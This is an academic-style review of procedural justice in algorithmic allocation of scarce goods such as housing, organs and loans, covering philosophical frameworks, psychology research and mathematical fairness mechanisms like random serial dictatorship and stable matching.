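# Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Resource Allocation: Transparency, User Control and Their Limits

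## Fair outcomes, fair procedures and the allocation problem

Procedural justice is the fairness of how a person or institution reaches a decision, and distributive justice is the fairness of who ends up with what. A decision can have either one without the other. For example, a school may run a fair contest that the wrong pupil wins, or a rigged one that the best pupil wins. Both kinds of justice matter most when resources are scarce, and charities, employers and public agencies now leave some of the allocation to computers. In the United States, according to Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, algorithms help determine which food banks receive donated goods and which workers get which shifts. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, adds housing for homeless people, organs for transplantation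 and places at elite public schools. Societies have decided not to sell most of these goods to the highest bidder, though practice varies by country and Iran, for example, has a market in kidneys.

An allocation algorithm takes in information about a group of people, such as their preferences, needs or scores, and divides a limited supply among them. The rule that turns this information into a division is called a mechanism. Unlike a prediction that affects one person alone, each allocation decision affects what others can receive. A bank that lends to everyone above a certain credit score can approve one applicant without refusing another, and a mistake in one file hurts one applicant. But when a housing agency has forty flats for two hundred households, moving one household up the list pushes another down, and correcting one household's score may mean taking a flat from a household that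 was about to get it. The difference is technical as well as moral. Das and two colleagues studied how audits can discourage people from misreporting their circumstances to gain a better score, and found that scarcity poses fundamentally different problems from a fixed threshold.

### Rival standards for a fair outcome

*Organizational Justice* (Colquitt, 2012), a psychology review, defines distributive justice as the degree to which a decision follows the appropriate allocation norm. The main difficulty is deciding which norm is appropriate. People tend to find equal shares fair when they want harmony in a group, and need-based shares fair when they care about each person's welfare.

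Even an allocator who cares about welfare must still choose a principle for distributing the resource. Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed and three patients. The bed would raise Ana's chance of survival from 10% to 20%, Ben's from 40% to 85%, and Cara's from 90% to 95%. Ana gets the bed if it goes to the patient in greatest need, Cara if it goes to the patient who will be best off afterwards, and Ben if it goes to the patient whose chances it improves most. Das takes these three principles from the political theorist Jon Elster, who studied how institutions such as draft boards and transplant bodies distribute goods and burdens. Das finds all three in use. Homelessness services in most of the United States allocate mainly by need. Some selective schools take the pupils who will do best in the end, whether or not the school contributes much to that. Battlefield medics treat the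 wounded who stand to gain most. Das does not think any one principle is best everywhere. Transplant programmes commonly put sicker patients first, even though operating earlier on healthier ones might produce better results overall, because people dislike living in a society that might abandon them.

Fair-division theory, a branch of economics and computer science, usually gives everyone equal priority and studies what each person can be guaranteed given their own preferences. For example, suppose two housemates, A and B, have to divide a bicycle, a desk and a camera, none of which they can split. Each spreads 1,000 points over the three items. A gives the bicycle 600, the desk 300 and the camera 100; B gives them 500, 100 and 400. A person's utility is the total number of points they gave to the items they receive, assuming that owning one item does not change the value of another. There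 are six ways to divide the items so that each person gets at least one.

| A receives | B receives | A's utility | B's utility | Product | Who envies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, desk | Camera | 900 | 400 | 360,000 | B |
| Bicycle | Desk, camera | 600 | 500 | 300,000 | Nobody |
| Desk | Bicycle, camera | 300 | 900 | 270,000 | A |
| Desk, camera | Bicycle | 400 | 500 | 200,000 | A |
| Bicycle, camera | Desk | 700 | 100 | 70,000 | B |
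| Camera | Bicycle, desk | 100 | 600 | 60,000 | A |

A division is Pareto efficient if no other division would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The bottom three rows fail this test. For instance, if A holds the desk and camera and B holds the bicycle, swapping everything raises A from 400 to 600 and leaves B at 500. The top three rows all pass, so efficiency rules out wasteful divisions but can't be used to choose among the rest.

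Nash welfare is the product of the utilities. Maximising it gives the bicycle and desk to A and the camera to B. Moving the desk from A to B would raise B's utility by a quarter, from 400 to 500, but lower A's by a third, from 900 to 600, so the product would fall. Nash welfare is attractive because it is zero whenever somebody gets nothing of value, and because it responds to proportional gains and losses, so doubling all of one person's points would not change which division has the highest product.

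Yet B would rather have A's share, because B values the bicycle and desk at 600 points and the camera at only 400. A division is envy-free when nobody prefers another person's share to their own. The only envy-free row of the table gives A the bicycle and B the desk and camera. A then values their own share at 600 and B's at 400, while B values both shares at 500. This division is also more equal, but it has a lower product and a lower sum (1,100 against 1,300).

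Das observes that designers of allocation systems have mostly borrowed their objectives from economics: the sum of utilities, their product, or the utility of the worst-off person. Here the sum and the product favour giving the desk to A, while the worst-off measure favours giving it to B, because that raises the lowest utility from 400 to 500. A can argue that the desk is worth three times as much to A as to B, and B can answer that a fair share is one its owner would not trade for the other person's. Both have their arithmetic right, and they cannot settle the disagreement by further calculation.

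The reported points may also be untruthful. If B knows how A will fill in the form and that the rule maximises the product, B can report 700 for the bicycle, nothing for the desk and 300 for the camera. The highest product then comes from giving A the desk and B the bicycle and camera, which are worth 900 by B's honest points.

### When a procedure can settle the matter

A and B may find it easier to agree on how to decide than on what to decide. Before they write down any points, neither knows which of them the product rule will favour. Each can also insist on conditions that favour neither of them, such as using the same form and keeping the rule fixed once the forms are in. Agreement gets harder as they learn more. Once A has seen both sets of points and can tell that the product rule would give A the desk, supporting the rule amounts to asking for the desk.

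How much an agreed procedure can settle depends on whether a right answer exists independently of it. Most later writers on this question start from *A Theory of Justice* (1999), in which the philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of procedural justice.

Perfect procedural justice requires a standard for the right outcome that people can state in advance and a procedure certain to meet it. Rawls's example is a cake that several people want to share equally. The person who cuts it takes the last piece, and so has a reason to cut equal slices. Rawls thought such cases "rare, if not impossible" where much is at stake, and the housemates show one reason why, which is that some goods, like the bicycle, can't be divided. If B sorts the goods into two piles, the most even split by B's points is the bicycle against the desk and camera. A picks the bicycle, and neither envies the other.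 If A sorts them, the most even split is the same, but B values the piles equally and may pick the bicycle. A then envies B, because A is left with the desk and camera, which are worth only 400 points to A. When two patients need a single kidney, no procedure can produce an envy-free result.

Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent standard for a fair outcome, but no procedure is guaranteed to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but a court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent man.

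Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for judging the outcome. In Rawls's example, if people freely enter a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the resulting distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, uses the example of a lottery in which every ticket has the same chance. Rawls also requires that the players actually place the bets. Almost any distribution could have come about through fair gambles, so that possibility alone does not justify a distribution.

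Rawls gives little support for treating an allocation algorithm as a case of pure procedural justice, in which any outcome is fair as long as the software ran as announced. He applied pure procedural justice to the basic institutions of a society, in which people produce goods together and acquire claims under known rules. He distinguished this from allocative justice, the division of a given stock of goods among definite people with known desires and needs, who did not produce the goods and have no prior claims on them. In that case, he wrote, it is natural to share the goods according to desires and needs, or even to maximise total satisfaction. Either principle provides a standard for judging the result, which the procedure may fail to meet.

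Food banks and housing agencies mostly do allocation in this sense, and their position is closer to a court's than to a casino's. If an agency means to house the most vulnerable people first, there is a right answer about who should get priority, but the agency relies on a proxy to estimate it. Das mentions the VI-SPDAT, a score that homelessness services have used to measure vulnerability, and notes concerns about its validity. A household with a wrong score has grounds for complaint even if the agency followed every rule.

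### Why people care how a decision comes about

Rawls asked when a procedure makes an outcome just, whereas psychologists have asked when people think a procedure is fair. Psychologists often call their subject "procedural justice" too, but their questionnaires measure perceived procedural fairness, and a process can score well on that while producing bad decisions.

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began this research in the early 1970s with simulated legal disputes, and summarized it in a 1975 book. They distinguished procedures by who holds two kinds of control. Process control is influence over the evidence and arguments that reach the decision-maker. Decision control is the power to shape the result directly. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) explains that people who bargain keep both. In mediation, they give up some process control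 but can still refuse a settlement. In an adversarial trial, they give up decision control but still present their own case. They give up both kinds of control when an inquisitor investigates and rules on the case.

Thibaut and Walker asked American students to judge such procedures from descriptions that avoided words like "lawyer" and "judge". A strong majority chose the adversarial one as the fairest. Later studies found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, which suggests it was not simply an American habit, although people in Asian countries tended to divide between the adversarial model and mediation. Researchers who design algorithms have adopted both ideas. For example, the framework by Lee and colleagues combines process control with outcome control, the power to appeal, reject or change an allocation after it is made.

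Thibaut and Walker had an instrumental explanation for their results. People want to present their case because it improves their chance of a fair outcome. Gerald Leventhal, a social psychologist who studied the sharing of rewards and not legal disputes, made the same assumption. In 1980 he proposed six rules by which people might judge an allocation procedure, which Bobocel and Gosse (2015), in *Procedural Justice*, set out as follows, here with a housing list as the illustration:

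1. Consistency. The procedure works the same way for everyone and from one time to the next. Two households with the same circumstances get the same priority, this month and next.
2. Bias suppression. Self-interest and fixed preconceptions stay out of the decision. A caseworker does not rank a cousin's application.
3. Accuracy. The decision rests on as much good information and informed opinion as possible. The agency does not rely on a medical form that is three years out of date.
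4. Correctability. There are opportunities to modify or reverse a wrong decision.
5. Representativeness. The procedure reflects the concerns of all the groups and individuals it may affect. Most researchers place voice, the chance to state one's views, under this rule.
6. Ethicality. The procedure fits the moral values of the person judging it. Applicants might reject covert surveillance of their homes even if it improved accuracy.

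Bobocel and Gosse point out that Leventhal's list was mostly speculation when he wrote it, though later surveys and experiments supported it. He did not expect people to give the six rules equal weight in every setting, and the rules can conflict. For example, more information may improve accuracy while the way it is gathered offends people's sense of decency. The Seattle committee that chose dialysis patients in the 1960s shows what can happen without the second rule. Das cites an account of how its members relied on judgments of "social worth" that gave heavy weight to economic status and reflected their own values.

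In 1988 the social psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued that the instrumental explanation was too narrow, because people also treat a procedure as evidence of their standing in the group that runs it. They notice whether the decision-maker is neutral, has intentions they can trust, treats them politely and respects their rights. On this relational view, people value voice even when it does not change the result, because being heard is part of being treated as somebody who counts. Lind and Tyler thought both motives operate together, with judgments of outcomes mattering more to satisfaction with a single decision and judgments of procedure mattering more to loyalty to the institution.

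Several kinds of evidence suggest that people value process control for more than the power it gives them over the outcome. The experiment in *decision control and process control effect procedural fairness* placed 119 undergraduates in apparent conflict with other participants and varied how much influence they had over the hearing (process control), whether the decision was binding, and whether it went their way. They rated the procedure fairer when they had more influence over the hearing, even when the decision was not binding. If process control were only a substitute for power over the outcome, it should have mattered much less in that case. Lee and colleagues, reviewing other studies, report that a chance to speak makes an outcome seem fairer even after the decision is final.

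People also act on this preference when money is involved. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending car-accident lawsuits worth up to $15,000 to mandatory but non-binding arbitration. MacCoun and colleagues found that cases took longer to finish. Few of them would have gone to trial anyway, and the share settled privately fell from 92% to 45%, because arbitration offered a hearing, which private settlement did not. Litigants rated the chance to tell their side of the story above winning or saving costs. In a later analysis of federal arbitration in nine states, perceived procedural fairness predicted whether litigants accepted an award better than the size of the award did (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). These are correlations, and people's ratings of procedures and outcomes overlap a good deal, so the figures alone cannot show which judgment drives the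 other. The laboratory experiments give better evidence of cause but are less realistic. MacCoun seems right that the argument rests on both kinds of evidence together.

Someone who values voice for instrumental reasons will want to know how often it changes the outcome, while someone who values it for relational reasons, as a sign of respect, may be content without knowing. MacCoun worries that this contentment leaves people open to manipulation. An agency could raise its fairness ratings by collecting comments from every applicant and answering each one politely, even if it ignored all of them when making decisions.

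A fair procedure cannot always make a bad outcome seem fair. The psychologist Linda Skitka and a colleague gave people independent evidence about whether a defendant was guilty. Due process affected how people saw the verdict when the case was ambiguous, but when they knew the defendant was innocent, they judged a conviction unfair even if the trial was conducted properly. Applicants for a flat or a food parcel often know their own need far better than any score can measure it, so a courteous hearing may do just as little to persuade a household that is sure it was ranked wrongly.

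## Frameworks that turn procedural justice into requirements for algorithms

To make its ranking software procedurally just, a housing agency must turn general principles such as "be neutral" and "let people speak" into specific rules about what it publishes, whose information the software uses and what happens when a household objects. Researchers have drawn such requirements from the psychology of fair procedures, the ethics of health rationing, the study of justice at work and the political theory of how institutions distribute scarce goods. The resulting frameworks overlap considerably and differ mainly over who judges whether a procedure is fair.

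### Transparency, control and four general principles

Lee and colleagues found no single accepted framework of procedural justice, so they built one from several, choosing the elements that matter most for software design. They divide these elements into transparency, control and a set of principles that apply at every stage.

Transparency begins with standards clarity, which means disclosing the rules. For an algorithm that divides goods within a group, this includes disclosing its inputs, model, definition of fairness and performance. People who don't know the rules guess at them and shape their answers to fit. An applicant who believes an agency favours working families may leave out a period of unemployment that would have raised her priority.

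An agency can also publish a bad rule, so the framework includes standards validity, which requires that people see the rule as fair and suited to the decision. Lee and colleagues cite research on layoffs in which people's judgments of fairness depended on whether they thought criteria such as seniority or merit were appropriate. Information representativeness applies Leventhal's rule, that a procedure should reflect the concerns of everyone affected, to the data and the standards. An agency allocating resources can largely meet this requirement by collecting input from each of those people.

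Outcome explanation comes after the decision, when the agency shows a household how its answers led to its place on the list. It matters most to those who do badly, because it can show them that the result was unavoidable, and they may take the effort to explain as a sign of respect. A designer can display the inputs beside the results or give a reason in words without the data. This choice is awkward for a housing list because a household's rank depends on everybody else's answers, so a complete explanation would reveal other people's circumstances.

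Process control lets people determine what data the algorithm uses or influence its rules. Lee and colleagues note that because an allocation affects everyone in the group, designers must also decide how to distribute this control among the members. Outcome control raises the same problem.

The general principles are consistency, competency, benevolence and voice. Consistency, which also comes from Leventhal, applies to everything from data collection to how the agency communicates results, and algorithms may be more consistent than people. Competency concerns the belief that the decision-maker is qualified, and benevolence the belief that it considers people's needs and tries to be fair. Voice requires a channel for opinions at each stage, and is easy to confuse with control. A household has voice if it can submit comments, process control if it can correct its file, and outcome control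 if it can file an appeal that could move it up the list.

Lee and colleagues expect the amount of each element to vary between systems. A ride-hailing company has trade secrets and authority over its drivers, whereas charities that share donated food may be making the decisions for themselves.

### Reasons that fair-minded people could accept

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin started from health insurance, where somebody has to decide which treatments not to pay for. Daniels had come to believe that theories of justice are too general to settle such disputes. What matters then, as *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* explains, is that patients who lose out can accept the moral authority of the people who decided. In 1997 Daniels and Sabin proposed an approach called accountability for reasonableness. Heinrichs (2023), in *Hammer or Measuring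 Tape?*, sets out its four conditions:

1. Publicity. The organisation publishes its decisions to limit care, along with its reasons.
2. Relevance. The reasons appeal to evidence and principles that fair-minded people, looking for terms they can justify to one another, accept as relevant.
3. Revision and appeals. People can challenge decisions, and the organisation can revise its policies in the light of new evidence or arguments.
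4. Enforcement. Voluntary or public regulation ensures that the organisation meets the other conditions.

The framework of Lee and colleagues has no equivalent of the last condition, so it would allow an agency to offer appeals one year and withdraw them the next. According to *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources for drugs*, organisations that assess new treatments are often committed to the approach that includes this condition, or to a similar one, and England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has written a commitment to fair process into its formal documents.

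Relevance is the hardest condition to apply. Heinrichs reports Alex Friedman's objection that reasonable people disagree about whether a patient's age is a relevant reason. Their answer depends on whether they think lives, years of life or chances of a full life should count equally. People who agree on which reasons are relevant may still weigh need against efficiency differently, and they may not even agree on which disagreements are reasonable.

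Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, applies the approach to algorithms because mathematics alone cannot settle which measure of fairness to use. His main example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker defended it by arguing that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Journalists at ProPublica criticised it because, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely to have received a medium or high risk score. Except in highly unrealistic cases, no algorithm can satisfy both measures. The first matters to a judge who needs to rely on a high score, and the second to a defendant who would not reoffend but could be wrongly rated a risk. Choosing a measure therefore favours some people's interests over others', and Wong concludes that the choice is political. He wants organisations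 to tell the public in non-technical language what an algorithm's consequences are and which groups it affects.

Heinrichs thinks the original conditions neglect the need to find out those consequences first. American kidney transplant policy once aimed to get the most years of healthy life from each organ. Many fair-minded people would accept that reason, and it doesn't mention race. But most donors were white, tissue matching affects how long a transplant lasts, and good matches are less common between populations. As a result, patients of colour received fewer transplants. A later policy gave less weight to matching, which narrowed the gap but lost some years of healthy life. Heinrichs would extend the relevance condition to require measuring such effects, since people cannot judge a rule by its stated reasons alone.

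### Whether fairness requires an explainable algorithm

An organisation can publish its reasons for using an algorithm without being able to explain how the algorithm reached a particular result. In *“Just” accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue that procedural fairness also requires explaining individual results when medical resources are scarce. They are answering the philosopher Alex John London, who holds that accuracy matters more and points out that doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works. But giving one patient lithium does not normally deprive another of treatment, whereas giving one patient a liver may mean that another dies.

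Their main example is liver allocation. Most countries give priority to the patients at greatest risk of dying soon, using a score called MELD that combines three blood-test results. Britain's Transplant Benefit System uses 28 variables, seven about the donor and 21 about the recipient, to direct each liver to the patient in whom it should last longest. This system is harder to follow, but each variable has a linear relationship with the result, so an analyst can still tell how much weight it carries. Neural networks could match organs more accurately by finding more complicated patterns, but an analyst cannot read those weights from them. Even if designers leave out a patient's address, occupation and ethnicity, some combination of clinical variables may act as a proxy for them.

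Rueda and colleagues conclude that such opacity makes it harder to detect bias, hold anyone responsible and tell patients why they were passed over. Da Silva (2023) disagrees in *Explainability, public reason, and medical artificial intelligence*. He argues that the public is owed reasons why a medical algorithm is permitted, which differs from an explanation of how it works. A transplant service might publish trials showing that its network saves more years of life, list the data it excludes and hear appeals, even if it could not explain any individual ranking.

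Da Silva's position answers the worry about bias fairly well, because auditors can compare a network's results for different groups without understanding its internal calculations, much as Heinrichs recommends. It is less convincing for the individual patient. If she suspects that she was denied a liver because of one wrong blood test, group averages won't show whether she is right, and an appeal panel that cannot trace the ranking has little to review. Some critics of explainable AI make an exception for decisions like this. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues doubt whether explanations produced afterwards improve accountability. But when kidney patients outnumber dialysis machines, they would use a model that people can understand from the start and accept some loss of accuracy as "the price we pay for procedural fairness".

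Accuracy and explainability do not always conflict, since some recent medical systems have both. Rueda and colleagues also allow opaque tools in some circumstances. For example, if there are three livers and three compatible patients, a network that only decides who gets which liver excludes nobody. They acknowledge that in the few available studies, people mostly preferred accuracy to explainability for scarce treatments.

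### Explanation and respect as separate kinds of justice

Rueda and colleagues treat explanation as part of a fair procedure. Psychologists who study organisational justice, or fairness at work, often treat it as a separate kind of justice. They call truthful and thorough explanation informational justice, and respectful and sincere treatment interpersonal justice. A housing agency that sent an applicant a complete and accurate account of her score in a condescending letter would provide informational justice but not interpersonal justice. Lee and colleagues include similar ideas under outcome explanation and benevolence, while other researchers combine informational and interpersonal justice into one category, interactional justice.

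*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026), the newest attempt to apply organisational justice to an allocation system, uses that combined version. The researchers worked with Kiva, an American nonprofit through which individuals lend small sums, usually $25, to borrowers around the world. By early 2026 Kiva had lent $2.4 billion to six million people. Its software recommends loans to lenders and so influences which borrowers they notice and fund. In three workshops between December 2024 and June 2025, nine employees from five departments discussed what would make search results and personalised emails fair.

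Many of the Kiva employees' concerns were about how loans are presented to lenders and had little to do with the final distribution of money. A clear photograph of a smiling borrower helps lenders see the person behind the request, but it also favours borrowers who can get a good photograph. Lenders need to know something about a borrower's country and circumstances, but many did not read this information when Kiva supplied all of it, so Kiva had to make the page collapsible. On procedure, employees disagreed about how far Kiva should intervene. One suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another worried about "playing God" and wanted lenders to choose between using recommendations and searching for themselves.

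The researchers used these discussions to propose indicators for staff to monitor. The indicators for interactional justice include the emotion that photographs convey and the depth of information lenders receive. Those for procedural justice include the time remaining on each loan, the share of users who do their own searches, and users' opinions of the algorithmic tools. For distributive justice, staff would compare the risk to lenders with the benefit to borrowers and collect feedback on whether people think the outcomes are fair. The researchers still plan to build these indicators into a dashboard, so nobody yet knows whether they would change Kiva's decisions.

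The study also shows how much the choice of participants matters. No borrowers or lenders took part, because privacy rules kept the researchers from lenders' details and a global population of borrowers posed practical and ethical difficulties. Employees spoke for both groups, and when they discussed autonomy they mostly meant that of lenders. None of the proposed indicators records whether a borrower can find out why few lenders saw her request, or can ask Kiva to do something about it, though these are the most important questions about the procedure for her.

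### Principles that institutions already use

Das proposes that designers learn from institutions that have long rationed goods. Elster studies local justice, meaning how an institution allocates one particular good, whereas theories such as Rawls's cover a whole society. Besides need, final outcome and greatest gain, institutions have used lotteries, waiting lists, quotas, age and sex (women and children first to the lifeboats), and influence, as when universities favour the children of graduates.

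These principles require very different things of a procedure. A lottery needs no information about people's lives, so an agency can disclose the whole rule in a sentence, and an appeal need only check that the agency ran the draw properly. Allocation by need requires somebody to measure need, and applicants can question that measurement. Allocation by greatest gain also requires a prediction of how each person would fare with and without the resource, which applicants can question too. Das concentrates on principles that require this kind of measurement or prediction because algorithms can contribute most there.

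Das would have designers answer four questions: which outcomes are desirable and how to measure them, how different people would do under each possible allocation, how to get the best results within the limits of fairness, and what incentives the system creates. Algorithms can help by estimating the losses a principle would cause before anyone adopts it. Das describes work in which he and two colleagues found that serving the most vulnerable first often sacrificed more overall efficiency than giving resources to those who would gain the most. They suggest that this difference may partly explain why societies accept triage in emergencies.

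The four questions do not cover disclosure or appeal, although Das does want designers to consult the people with a stake in the system. Elster's list describes what institutions do, including admission by family connection, so it cannot by itself establish what they ought to do. Das adds that decisions that each seem just locally can together create a larger problem for one group. A family might lose out under defensible rules at the school, the clinic and the housing office, with no single institution responsible for the combined effect.

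| Framework | Disclosure | Participation | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The rules, and how inputs led to each result | Input from everyone involved, influence over data or rules, and voice at each stage | Power to appeal, reject or change a result |
| Accountability for reasonableness | Decisions and the reasons for them | No direct role, but fair-minded people must accept the reasons as relevant | Challenges to decisions and revision of policies, with enforcement |
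| Organisational justice | Truthful and thorough explanations, given respectfully | A chance for those affected to state their views | Correction of wrong decisions |
| Local justice, as Das applies it | No specific duty, though designers must define their goal | Consultation with stakeholders | No specific duty |

### Procedures that merely feel fair

Lee and colleagues define procedural justice as the perceived fairness of a decision-making process, and aim to help designers build algorithms that people will see as fair and adopt. This leaves the framework open to the manipulation MacCoun worried about. An agency might meet the benevolence requirement by telling applicants it wants the best for all of them, and the competency requirement by praising its engineers. Explanations can also shift blame. In a laboratory test of the framework, some participants held the algorithm less responsible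 once they saw how their own inputs had shaped the result.

This objection is weaker against transparency and outcome control. Lee and colleagues state that transparency does not guarantee fairness. It lets people examine the standard, which they may decide is unfair. Outcome control depends on whether a household can actually get its ranking changed, regardless of how it answers a questionnaire. The objection is strongest against competency, benevolence and standards validity, all of which Lee and colleagues define by what people believe.

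Belief also matters for its own sake. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to power, that its use is rightful. Without that belief, he argues, even accurate and beneficial systems meet resistance. He doubts that companies can create this belief through good procedures, writing that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship." Meta's Oversight Board, for instance, reviews decisions about what people may post and publishes reasoned opinions. This may make the decisions less arbitrary, but it does not explain why a company should set the rules for so much public speech.

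This is reassuring only if people notice who wrote the rules. Social media users argue about that constantly, but an applicant for a flat may never learn that a contractor designed the score. Accountability for reasonableness offers more protection because it tests the reasons themselves rather than whether applicants were satisfied, but it raises Friedman's problem of deciding whose judgment counts as fair-minded. An agency would do well to treat low ratings as a sign that something may be wrong and to be cautious about taking reassurance from high ones.

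### When the same rule treats unlike cases alike

Consistency seems to be the element of procedural justice that software can supply most easily. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue that in an unjust society, software may only appear consistent. They accept the common view that procedural justice requires treating like cases alike, but dispute which cases are alike.

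Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach imagine an American mortgage lender whose algorithm accurately predicts who will default. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. A couple applies from a district where lenders once refused to do business because of the residents' race, and which still has underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby. Another applicant has the same credit risk but no such disadvantage. The algorithm rejects them all, and its predictions may be correct. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach object that injustice has influenced both the facts in the applications and the risk itself. The algorithm will remain accurate for as long as the injustice lasts, and it does not consider the cause of each person's risk.

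Deleting race from the data does not solve the problem, because other information, such as postcodes, can stand in for it. Even average temperature can do so, because districts that lenders once shunned tend to have more pavement and fewer trees, which makes them hotter. Deleting race also prevents staff from seeing how much it affects the results. More sophisticated methods still depend on someone's judgment of how similar people are. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, for example, proposed a formal condition that two people's chances of each outcome may differ no more than the people themselves do. Someone must first decide how to measure the difference between people, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach regard that as a moral decision that no formula can make.

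They therefore propose a broader standard, Wide Procedural Justice. Under it, designers should use data that reveal the effects of injustice, and staff should not decide how to treat somebody based only on an algorithm's output. A loan officer who sees a high-risk score should ask whether there are options besides refusal, whether refusal would harm this applicant more than another, and whether the officer's own biases are affecting the decision. If the officer is reasonably certain that injustice has disadvantaged an applicant, that applicant should get a more lenient rate than someone who looks similar on paper.

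Heinrichs objects that this account defines procedural injustice in terms of structural injustice without independently defining structural injustice. He prefers the simpler claim that any decision procedure is unjust if it leaves out relevant information. He also responds to the call for caution, arguing that if algorithms can measure the effects of past injustice, it would be negligent not to use them for that purpose.

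One of his examples helps to separate two complaints that the mortgage case combines. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using their past medical costs to predict how much care they would need. Among patients with the same past costs, patients of colour were significantly sicker. When the researchers used health instead of costs, many more patients of colour qualified. The mistake is clear without a theory of structural injustice, because the programme was meant to find patients with high needs and its score treated people with different needs as equals. The mortgage algorithm, by contrast, measures what the lender wants to know. The complaint there is that the lender ought to care why the risk is high, and someone could reply that repairing injustice is a job for governments, not lending procedures. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach anticipate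 some of this resistance, saying that sceptics can accept all the same duties without calling them procedural justice.

Scarcity makes those duties harder to fulfil. A housing agency that moves a household up its list to allow for past discrimination needs to know enough about the households it displaces to be sure the change is fair. It also cannot suspend judgment for long while a flat stands empty. But agencies that allocate by need have less reason than lenders to ask who caused a disadvantage, because a household made poorer or sicker by injustice should already rank higher if the score measures need properly. The more pressing danger for them is a score that understates the needs of some groups, like the one Obermeyer and colleagues found, and applying such a score consistently repeats the error.

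## Mathematical definitions of a fair procedure

A housing agency that promises to treat applicants consistently must define what would break that promise. Economists and computer scientists have proposed definitions exact enough to prove or calculate whether a mechanism satisfies them. Some require that people with equal claims have equal chances. Others require that everyone have the same influence over a joint decision, or that a model use acceptable information and apply the same logic to different groups. A mechanism can satisfy one definition and fail another.

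### Equal chances

The simplest requirement, equal treatment of equals, is that two people with the same preferences and priority must have the same probability of getting each item. If two such households want one flat, any rule that picks the winner without randomness fails this requirement, because one household is certain to get the flat and the other has no chance. A coin toss meets it by giving each household a probability of one half.

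Random serial dictatorship extends the coin toss to many people and many items. The agency draws an order at random, with every order equally likely, and each household in turn takes its favourite of the remaining flats. The mechanism is also strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. A household's list only determines which flat it takes on its turn, so the kind of false report that helped housemate B would not help here.

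The draw can waste chances, though. Suppose four households apply for four flats. Households 1 and 2 rank them A, B, C, D, while households 3 and 4 rank them B, A, D, C. If households 1 and 2 come first, one takes A and the other takes its second choice, B, which was the first choice of households 3 and 4. Over all 24 possible orders, each household's chances of getting each flat are as follows.

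| | Flat A | Flat B | Flat C | Flat D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household 1 or 2 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Household 3 or 4 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |

All four households would be better off if they traded chances before the draw. Households 1 and 2 would give up their chances of B and D in return for the others' chances of A and C. Households 1 and 2 would then each have an even chance of A or C, and households 3 and 4 would each have an even chance of B or D.

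Han, in *A theory of fair random allocation under priorities*, finds that this kind of waste is common when agencies break ties by lottery and then run a fixed mechanism, and that the results are usually unfair even before the draw. His approach works with the probabilities directly. One special case is the probabilistic serial mechanism, in which everyone claims probability of their favourite available item at the same speed until none is left, then moves on to the next. This gives the four households exactly the chances they would have traded for, but unlike random serial dictatorship, it is not strategy-proof.

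Equal chances are harder to define when both sides have preferences, as when trainee doctors and hospitals rank each other. A matching is stable if no trainee and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got. Stable matchings are usually found by deferred acceptance, in which trainees apply in order of preference and hospitals accept them only provisionally until no applications remain. Every trainee then gets the best result they could have in any stable matching, while every hospital gets the worst. The advantage goes to the hospitals if they make the offers instead.

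Klaus and Klijn (2004), in *Procedurally Fair and Stable Matching*, point out that any matching rule that doesn't use chance will favour somebody in some markets. They therefore call a random mechanism procedurally fair if every participant has the same probability of moving at each point in the procedure. Their main example, employment by lotto, is a random serial dictatorship over stable matchings. The organiser randomly draws a participant from either side of the market, and that participant keeps only the stable matchings that give them their best available partner. Further draws narrow the list until one matching remains.

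Giving participants an equal chance to move first can still rule out the result that many people would think fairest. Klaus and Klijn describe a market with three participants on each side, say trainees and hospitals, and three stable matchings. One matching gives all the trainees their first choice and all the hospitals their last, another does the reverse, and the third gives everyone their second choice. Whoever moves first picks the best matching for their own side, so each extreme has a probability of one half and the compromise is never chosen. An adjusted mechanism that also accounts for the fairness of the result always chooses the compromise. *Fair Procedures for Fair Stable Marriage Outcomes* offers faster algorithms that aim for both a fair procedure and a fair result.

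Klaus and Klijn equate their definition with Rawls's pure procedural justice, in which an outcome is fair only because the procedure is. But they restrict the draw to stable matchings, and stability is a test of outcomes, so their procedure is less pure than a fair bet. Equal treatment at one step also does not guarantee equal treatment in the final matching. In *On Fairness and Stability in Two-Sided Matchings* (2021), hospitals draw their rankings at random in a way that treats similar doctors alike, and deferred acceptance then matches doctors to hospitals. A doctor who wants a certain hospital most can still be less likely to get it than a similar doctor.

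Some economists use the term "procedural fairness" without requiring equal chances. *On fairness of multi-center allocation problems* (Cheng and Feng, 2026) studies transplant centres that exchange organs. Each centre ranks only its own patients. The highest-ranked patient in a centre may take or trade any of its organs, and lower-ranked patients may use what remains. An allocation is procedurally fair if no group of patients could all do better by trading the organs they are entitled to use.

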